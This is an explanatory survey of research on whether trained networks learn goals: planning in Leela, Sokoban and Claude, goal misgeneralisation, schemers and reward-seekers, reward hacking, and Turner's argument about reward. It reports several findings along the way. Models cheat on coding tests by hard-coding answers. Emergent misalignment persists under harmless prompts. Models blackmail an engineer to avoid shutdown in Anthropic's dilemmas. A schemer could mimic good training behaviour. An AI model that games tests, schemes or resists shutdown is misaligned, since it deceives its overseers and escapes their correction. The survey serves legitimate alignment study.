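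Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When steered away from cautious play, the network solved 71.7% of them.

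Leela's network has a second output, an estimate of who will win. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. Leela therefore can't be choosing moves simply by comparing these estimates. The network is trained to match the results of a search program, which gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average in these puzzles, so the training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Part of the network finds the checkmate, but a learned preference for safe moves overrides it.

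### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the rules and no built-in planning program.

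The researchers used probes to look for a small piece of a plan at each square, such as whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these pieces formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in some levels the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded predicted its later moves more accurately.

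They then tried to change the network's plans, using 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the short route and a pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. In the network's last layer, this made it solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. In 200 other levels they tried to change a box's planned route, and succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Changing the box's route worked less well in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

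*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds these plans. The network has sets of activations, called channels, with one number for each square of the grid. A high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When the researchers made the numbers at a wall positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall.

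Erasing what the 59 channels that hold plans had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%. The network builds alternative plans, discards those that fail and keeps one, which is enough to count as search.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser with an objective slightly different from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so it favours short routes. To test whether the network does too, they started it with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network took the longer route when both were two squares from completion, but took the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had two. The network therefore picks a route that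 it can complete quickly and strongly. Short routes normally take less time to build, so ease of completion was a good proxy for length in training.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described an experiment on whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which writes word by word, plans how a line of verse will end before beginning it. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." At the line break, before the second line began, the researchers found features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) for the rhyme sound and for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit".

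Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write towards "habit" instead, which changed words in the middle of the line as well as the last one. Steering towards a different last word worked only when the researchers intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

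Other models seem to plan less. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later words did. Patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme switched Gemma-3-27B to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. It hardly ever switched the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which kept relying on the activations at the last word of the first line. With probes alone, all three models would have appeared to plan at the line break. Even Gemma may have been carrying forward a sound without having chosen a word.

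In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter test, in which the planned word must also shape the words before it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" instead of "a". In Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the ability to plan in this way increased with size. The models often identified a rhyme in advance when completing couplets, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

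### How much of the definition these networks meet

The table compares the three main cases with the parts of Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

| Network | Search among options | Objective separate from the plan | Effect of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Look-ahead, with some evidence of several lines | It estimates who will win, but its move can contradict the estimate | Patching future moves makes the correct move less likely |
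| Sokoban network | Yes | Not clearly, since the same activations hold the plan and its value | Changing the plan changes the route |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Several candidate words, but no sign that it compares whole lines | Partly, since the rhyme and the word have different features | Changing either affects the last word |

The Sokoban network comes closest to being an optimiser, but whether it qualifies depends on how strictly we read "explicitly represented". Nobody has found a separate formula in it that scores finished plans. An observer can still work out its objective from how it operates, because its weights strengthen routes that join boxes to targets and weaken those that hit walls. The looser definition of an optimiser requires only that, so Taufeeque and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable.

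The interventions on the Sokoban networks changed the plan but not the objective. Moving a network's internal marker for a target to an empty corner wouldn't change the objective, because the network would still plan to put boxes on targets but would have the wrong location for one of them. An intervention that changed the objective would make the network plan just as well to keep boxes off targets. The rhyme sound in the couplet is more like an objective that researchers can swap, but it lasts for only one line.

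These experiments show that ordinary training can produce planning, but not how common planning is. Chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead unusually strongly, and Jenner and colleagues kept only positions where it was likely to matter.

### Whether failures are consistent

A system that steers towards an outcome over a long task should make errors that lean in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

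error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose a customer is owed a refund of $10. A model that always offers $14 has an error of 4² = 16, all of it from bias. A model that offers $6 half the time and $14 the other half also has an error of 16, but its average is right, so all the error is variance. A third model that offers $12 or $16 equally often has a bias² of 16, a variance of 4 and an error of 20. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error, which is 0%, 100% and 20% for these models.

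They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

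Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were less consistent or about the same. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser descending a simple loss. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

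In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that this prediction relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". By the paper's measure, a model that was almost always right would be highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also thinks most of the results on size show that larger models are equally or more coherent. One of the researchers replied that the blog post had overstated the implications, and that the measure covers only whether errors agree across separate attempts. The revised paper makes this clearer by using the narrower term "error-incoherence".

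That concession matters because an agent that adopted a different unintended goal in every attempt, and pursued each one steadily, would also score as incoherent. Most of the tasks also had a correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the tasks' objectives matched what the researchers intended, so the experiments mainly show how models fail at problems they are trying to solve. They would rarely reveal a model that was trying to do something else.

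*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that sorting questions by reasoning length doesn't provide enough evidence to settle the conclusion. Splitting the attempts at each question into two halves partly answers this objection, because both halves address the same question. The split still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that has become confused may also reason for longer. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single measure hides different kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

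The models date from 2025, and RobertM points out that AI companies are working hard to make agents reliable over long tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how consistently agents behave in late 2026.

### Whether stated preferences are consistent

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, seems to support the opposite view. It examines whether the choices language models say they would make across many scenarios fit a utility function. They do if we can give every outcome a number so that the model always prefers the one with the higher number. No such numbers exist for a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A stricter test uses gambles. If a model values one outcome at 10 and another at 0, it should value an even chance of either at 5. The paper reports that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and concludes that models develop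 value systems of their own.

The finding about consistency is easier to accept than the conclusion about values. A model might say it would rather solve a customer's problem than end the chat early, yet still end chats early when it has the chance. Consistent answers could also come from imitating a consistent person, and a more capable model should be better at imitation. The utility function is also the researchers' summary of the answers. To show that a model uses something like it, researchers would have to find it in the model's activations, change it and see whether the model's actions changed as well as its answers.

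The two studies don't contradict each other, because *Utility Engineering* compares a model's choices between many outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues compare repeated attempts at one task. A model could state consistent preferences and still behave erratically during a long programming task.

### Goals supplied by the prompt

All these studies might be looking for the goal in the wrong place. A language-model agent usually consists of a model, a prompt that states a task, and software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. On this view, the goal is in the prompt, and the model's weights supply only the ability to pursue it. Suppose the prompt tells a customer-service agent to get a broken boiler repaired by Friday. The agent emails an engineer, gets no reply and phones another. If the prompt had told it to cancel the repair, the same weights would have produced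 the opposite outcome.

The experiments partly support this. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet, researchers found the required rhyme among the model's activations. So a goal given in a prompt can take effect through representations inside the network, at least for a line of verse. The Sokoban network gets no instructions. Its input shows where the targets are, but its weights alone make it push boxes onto them.

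The surrounding software can also supply search that the network lacks. When Sandmann and colleagues reconnected Leela's network to its search program, the combined engine solved forgotten puzzles if it had enough time. Software can also make a model more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent acting in the real world can't always combine attempts this way, because it may be unable to undo one before making another.

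A language model can search in writing by listing several options in its reasoning and comparing them. Researchers can then read the plan without a probe, but the text may not describe everything that happens inside the model. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1, but its activations showed that it had estimated the rough size of the answer and separately worked out the last digit, then combined the two.

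Even when the prompt states the goal, the weights still matter because they determine how the model interprets the prompt. When instructed to close as many complaints as possible, one model may solve customers' problems and another may just mark them as solved. An experimenter can separate the influence of the weights from that of the prompt by giving one model many different prompts, and many models the same prompt. If a model keeps steering towards an outcome that none of its prompts mentions, the weights are the likely source. If the outcome changes whenever the instruction does, the agent as a whole is aiming at the task it was given rather than the score used to train the model.

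## Why a high training score does not settle which goal was learned

Even when a model steers towards an outcome because of its weights and not its prompt, we can't tell from a high training score which outcome that is. We can see why from the helpline formula. Suppose it has two parameters and predicts a wait of a × callers + b minutes, and the data still hold one record, of 2 callers and a 6-minute wait. Both a = 3, b = 0 and a = 1, b = 4 fit that record perfectly, but with 10 callers ahead, the first predicts 30 minutes and the second predicts 14.

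Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several answers equally well. Networks have the same problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs, and that which one training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance. Success in training therefore can't establish the fourth premise, that a system aims at its training objective.

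### An agent that learned to run right

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

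*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

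Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. The reward was correct, unlike the boat-racing program's, and the failure wasn't plain incompetence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was plain incompetence. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle but still followed the partner and lost points, although it could observe its score.

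The CoinRun agent may have learned to run right, or it may have learned to head for the wall where the coin used to be. To test this, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going. Yet the network's other output, an estimate of future reward, was highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. Training on one reward had given two parts of the same system different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

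Calling either of these a goal takes some care. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour look like competent pursuit of something, not that the system represent it internally, so a habit of pressing "right" while jumping over obstacles would qualify. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their work doesn't demonstrate a network with its own internal search. CoinRun shows that an agent rewarded for coins doesn't necessarily aim at them, but it leaves open whether the agent had a learned goal in the strict sense.

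Language models can make the same kind of mistake without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown letters and then did a sum. In every example, a good answer came after a question. When Gopher was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6 before answering.

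### How much variety repairs the problem

Developers can make training favour the intended goal by including situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and randomising its position in more levels helped further.

How often training must distinguish the intended goal from a similar one depends on the task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in three small mazes. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training levels. The threshold was also about 10% in the second maze, but only 1% in the third.

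They also proved that rare exceptions during training may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose every level is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 points on average. Training never quite reaches the best possible score, so if it stops within 0.02 points of the best, it could produce this mouse. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on the network's own tendencies. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, even a perfect score can't rule out this mouse.

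A better method is to train more often on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. In the corner maze, every practical version they tried worked when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. But in a harder maze with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible score were wrong.

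The method also assumes that developers can create the revealing situations and score them correctly. This is easy when the goal is cheese, but a customer-service model would need a grader who can tell whether the customer's problem was solved or the customer was merely pleased. Armstrong and colleagues instead had their program propose two possible rewards that fitted the training levels. A person chose one, and after further training on it the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The 100,000 training levels had not been enough to identify the right reward, and a single human judgement was, although in this case the right reward was one of the two options.

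### Three motives with the same score

The same reasoning applies to a model that writes code. In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats an AI system as a collection of patterns of computation that gain or lose influence over its actions. To judge a possible motive, we work out what it would make the system do in training, then ask how much those actions would strengthen the motive. "Motive" here is a way of predicting behaviour and implies nothing about how the network works inside.

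In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose 5 out of 100 tasks have a faulty test that a correct program fails. If we ignore the reward model's score, an agent that cares only about writing correct programs passes every test on 95 tasks, while an agent with any of the first three motives in the table can do so on all 100.

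| Motive | Why it scores as it does in training | Possible behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or being selected | It favours whatever raises the score | Keeps doing what would score well, and might tamper with the grading |
| A long-term outcome, with reward as a means | A low score could cost the agent its influence | Works towards that outcome, perhaps by gaining power |
| A patchwork of proxies | Passing tests, pleasing the reward model and other habits together cover every source of reward | Anything from normal service to odd choices where the proxies no longer fit |
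| Correct programs, as the developers intended | It loses points when a test is faulty | Writes correct programs |

An agent that wants one programming language to replace all others might still write excellent programs in any language during training, because otherwise the developers might change it or never release it. The AI safety literature calls such a system a schemer. Its training record would look exactly like that of an agent that only wanted reward.

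Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that "wanting reward" covers several possibilities. An agent could want a high score for the whole task, or for its current action alone, or it could want to be released whatever its score. Developers who inspect their models could truthfully tell an agent that it may set its own reward in an isolated test, and see whether it does. An agent that wants immediate reward has reason to accept, if it believes them, while one that wants to be released has reason to decline. Discarding every model that accepts could therefore leave the developers with models whose motives are harder to notice.

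This is a useful way to list the motives an agent might have learned, but they are "equally favoured" only under strong assumptions. The agent has to understand its situation well enough to act on its motive, and training has to continue until the agent earns the highest possible reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that current models finish training well short of that point. Many never try the shortcuts that would earn more, so training never reinforces those shortcuts. If an agent that wants to write correct programs never thinks of cheating on the five tasks in 100 where cheating would earn more, training could easily leave its motive in place. Mallen and Shlegeris's model also leaves out changes of motive that come from an agent's own reflection, or from notes that agents pass to one another after release.

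### What might break the tie

When several goals would earn the same training score, simplicity is the usual candidate for what decides between them. One goal that applies everywhere might need fewer parameters than a long list of habits, and training would reinforce it in every task instead of a few. This favours wanting reward, or wanting a long-term outcome, over a collection of habits. Redwood Research thinks that wanting reward may then be favoured over scheming, because a schemer must also reason that it should seek reward only while this serves its real aim. If that condition never makes a difference in training, the extra reasoning could gradually disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward.

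A goal that is simple to state can require a complicated network. Working out afresh how to earn reward takes more computation than following a habit, and a few habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader. The CoinRun agent's proxy was simple in that the agent didn't need to recognise a coin to pursue it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Neither "yellow things" nor "diagonal lines" is obviously the simpler goal, and we often can't tell which goal is simpler for a network until we see what it has learned.

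What a model has learned earlier may matter more. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already learned a great deal about how helpful people behave, and the experiments with random rewards showed how much a starting model can contribute to the result. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether earlier training affects the values a model adopts. After pre-training, they trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. The same examples fitted two different sets of values, and two models trained on them could adopt different values depending on which specification the earlier documents had discussed.

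The order of events within reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. Suppose a coding agent tries a crude way of fooling the tests early on, and a grader catches and penalises it several times. The agent may stop trying to fool the tests and never discover a subtler method that would have worked. Another copy that found the subtler method first would learn to fool the tests, even though the same grader scored both.

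### Whether counting goals settles it

Some people use a counting argument to predict that training will lead to scheming. They say that only a few goals amount to wanting reward, but a vast number of long-term goals would give an agent a reason to score well as a means to something else. They conclude that if training picks one of the goals that lead to high scores, it will most likely pick one that leads to scheming.

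Critics answer that a count means nothing until we know how likely training is to arrive at each goal. The helpline formula is an example. Infinitely many pairs of a and b fit its single record, since any pair with 2a + b = 6 fits. Yet gradient descent with small steps always ends at a = 2.4 and b = 1.2 if it starts from a = 0 and b = 0, and at a = 0.4 and b = 5.2 if it starts from a = 0 and b = 5. For 10 callers, these formulas predict 25.2 and 9.2 minutes. The starting point and the update rule determine which pair training reaches, regardless of how many other pairs fit.

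If we counted the functions that fit a training set, we would also expect trained networks to hardly ever work on new examples, because far more of those functions fail on new examples than succeed. In practice, networks often do well on new examples that resemble the training examples, so training must be much more likely to produce some of these functions than others.

The critics are right that the count alone does not give a probability. It is still some reason to doubt anyone who is sure that training will produce the one goal they have in mind, because they too must explain why training would produce that goal rather than another. Nobody can do the calculation that was easy for the helpline on a network with billions of parameters. Experiments that hold the rewarded behaviour fixed and vary something else are a better guide to which goal was learned.

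### The same answers under a different instruction

In one such experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and capital letters. The model carried both habits over to unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained another copy on the same answers, but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without the instruction, this copy replied in English, still often in capitals.

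They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.01 normally and 0.9 when told to speak Spanish. The loss from the choice of language is 4.61 without the instruction and 0.11 with it, so training has little left to correct. The capitals remain surprising, and the model learns to use them as a general habit.

The technique also works on cheating. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its expected answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model picked up less of the cheating. With two of the four prompts tested, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. The wording of the prompt matters, though. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the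 user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

Both teams had the models imitate fixed answers, so no reward was involved. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used the technique in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The prompt can state that shortcuts are allowed on coding tasks, while the grader still rewards the same programs. Their concern was emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique greatly reduced this spread. A plausible explanation is that a model that takes a forbidden shortcut is practising disobedience, while a model that takes a permitted one is following instructions.

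Dubiński and colleagues found that the bad behaviour may only be hidden. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which Tan and colleagues had found to prevent most of the spread of bad behaviour. The model still gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking". Diluting the insecure code with harmless data had a similar weakness. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a prompt asked for the answers in the format of Python code.

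A near-perfect result on a safety test therefore leaves the same doubt as a high training score, because a model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves badly only around code can both get that result. These experiments were small and artificial, and the technique did reduce bad behaviour overall. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, only the exact training instruction still produced misaligned answers, in 11.6% of cases. The figure was 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers.

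### Correct labels and more cheating

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time. They discarded every solution in which it cheated, checked the rest by hand, and trained the model on the honest solutions with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt. On new tasks of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. When they left the encouragement in the training prompts, cheating fell.

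The likely reason is the reasoning before each program. Half of the honest examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. The model learned to think about the tests unprompted, and on new tasks this sometimes led it to take a shortcut. Training on the same data also raised cheating in GPT-4o. It lowered cheating in two GPT-4.1 models that already cheated a lot, but by less than ordinary training did.

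The training and test tasks came from the same source, so this isn't underdetermination of the CoinRun kind. The labels were correct but covered only the final programs, while the loss also covered every word of the reasoning. It was true that the model was trained on honest solutions, but that description left out most of what it was learning to produce. The study used only 146 examples in one coding setting, and Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. Nobody has yet trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible.

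### Teaching reasons as well as examples

The reasoning in training data might spread good habits as well as bad ones. Anthropic had found that AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behaviour out of the company's Claude models. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, the obvious method, training the model on good responses to many similar dilemmas, reduced blackmail in the test only from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, blackmail fell to 3%.

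Another set of training data, in which a user faced an ethical problem and the model gave careful advice, looked nothing like the test. ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog, reports that 3 million tokens (words and word fragments) of this advice improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also did better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well helped too.

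The separate assessment is the more important result because a model that has learned to be decent and one that has learned to avoid blackmail in stories about engineers will both do well on a test made of such stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. The advice used as training data contained no such stories for a model to recognise, so an improvement after training on it must come from something more general.

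The model could have learned concern for the people involved, or a habit of reasoning through the ethics before acting, and either would produce the results Anthropic measured. The two might lead to different behaviour if a model had to act without time to reason, or if it found a clever ethical argument for doing harm.

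## Whether systems trained with rewards pursue reward

Any high score in reinforcement learning is consistent with the system having reward itself as its goal. Sutton and Barto give every agent this goal in their textbook, and in the early 2020s prominent writers on AI risk expected capable systems to act on it by seizing control of whatever issued their reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats kept stimulating their brains' pleasure centres through implanted electrodes instead of seeking food. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that these writers misunderstood what reward does.

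### How reward changes a policy

Suppose a person trains a cleaning robot by pressing a button each time it puts a piece of rubbish in the bin. When the robot comes across rubbish, it can bin it or leave it. Two internal signals can influence this choice. The signal s is 1 when the robot sees rubbish, and the signal b is 1 when it predicts that the person will press the button. Their weights are u and v, and the robot bins the rubbish with probability

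p = 1/(1 + e^(−(u × s + v × b))).

Under REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, binning the rubbish leads to these updates:

change in u = learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × s

change in v = learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × b.

The robot gets no reward for leaving the rubbish, so the weights don't change. If both weights start at 0, p is 0.5. With a learning rate and reward of 1, if the robot sees rubbish, isn't predicting a press and bins it, u rises by 0.5 and v stays at 0. The probability of binning rises to 0.62. A reward of 2 would have doubled the change in u and raised the probability to 0.73. As in the refund example, the reward scaled the change without being an input, and the robot has acquired only a stronger tendency to bin rubbish when it sees some.

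If the robot was already predicting a press, however, u and v both rise by 0.5, and the robot then bins rubbish partly because it expects the button to be pressed. Turner thinks this is the most direct way for an agent to come to care about reward, and it requires the agent to already be making decisions with reward in mind, so that training can strengthen that habit. He saw no reason to expect such thoughts early in training, and pointed out that nobody expects a robot working in a blue room to start binning rubbish for the sake of blue walls.

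The comparison with blue walls is a little unfair, because the robot will sometimes work in other rooms, while reward accompanies every update that strengthens binning. The example is also simpler than a real network, where an update can create links that played no part in the original action. Turner withdrew his general claim that reward reinforces the computations that preceded it, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This correction doesn't affect his main point that the trained policy needn't contain the reward, even though the update rule does.

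### Reward without the task, or the task without reward

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, if a robot rewarded by a button press for binning rubbish were a reward optimiser, it would press the button itself and leave the rubbish on the floor rather than bin the rubbish with the button disconnected. The definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

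Turner predicted that a robot trained to put rubbish in a bin would choose the rubbish over a button that gave it reward. A robot that cared about rubbish and understood its own training would even have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and less rubbish would reach the bin. Turner expected capable agents to value reward somewhat, but not as their main aim. He also thought that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This example is awkward for his view, although he doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal.

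The usual reply to Turner is that training selects for agents that earn reward. He answered by comparing training to human evolution, and added that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always occurs with it.

Turner also rejects arguments based on mathematical proofs that some learning algorithms find the policy with the most reward, because those proofs assume that the agent tries everything often enough. A person who learned this way would eventually cross the world to take the most rewarding drug available, and a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

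### Programs that do maximise reward

Some AI systems use reward to choose what to do. AlphaZero, which is rewarded for winning, searches ahead for moves that raise its estimated chance of winning. Developers can also have a language model write 20 answers, score them with a reward model and show the user the highest-scoring one. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without built-in planning, which still include the usual reinforcement learning methods for language models.

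The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the claim fails even there, because a simple training method can produce a network that has learned to plan. In Branwen's example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no inputs learns to pull left, and if the reward then moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left until more training changes its weights. A network that receives a record of its past rewards can learn to switch levers when the rewards stop. It pulls left perhaps five times without reward, then changes to the right lever, although its weights haven't changed.

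This example shows that policy-gradient training can produce a system that tracks reward. But the network receives its rewards as an input, which the cleaning robot does not, and its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward. The task and the reward never conflict, so we can't use Turner's test to determine which one the network pursues.

Christiano raised a more serious objection in a comment under the essay. Once a system understands its situation, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will usually score better than trying to do the task, so training should gradually favour choosing that way. For example, suppose the person sometimes presses the button by mistake when the robot throws away a clean plate. There is no rubbish in view, so s is 0, and only the prediction of a press favours binning the plate. Training therefore increases v alone.

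Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that an agent doesn't explore everything. It might come to care about the task from its first few examples, and later avoid experiences that would change this. Christiano answered that limited exploration would preserve the agent's concern for the task only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Christiano's argument is stronger for language models, because their graders make mistakes on ordinary tasks. An agent can learn that pleasing the grader differs from doing the job without discovering a reward button. How far training then moves it toward pleasing the grader depends on how often the two conflict and on what else the network already does well.

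### What Turner has changed his mind about

Turner has since accepted one important criticism. In 2022 he reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. But a language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. In the robot example, the signal b is available from the start, and training can strengthen it.

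He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, partly because the text models are trained on also says that clever AI systems try to get reward, and models may imitate them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports the general mechanism, though it did not test reward-seeking in particular. It trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and found that discussion of misaligned AI could make the finished models less aligned.

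Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't by itself produce a reward optimiser. He argues that people who think the behaviour of recent models disproves this are confusing two things, both called "reward hacking". In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to get a high score, such as writing the expected answers into a program. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that calculates it. Nearly all observed cheating is specification gaming, which a model can do out of habit.

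He also warns against reading too much into a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AI systems talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking it for its own sake. The warning is fair, so researchers need experiments in which these possibilities lead to different actions.

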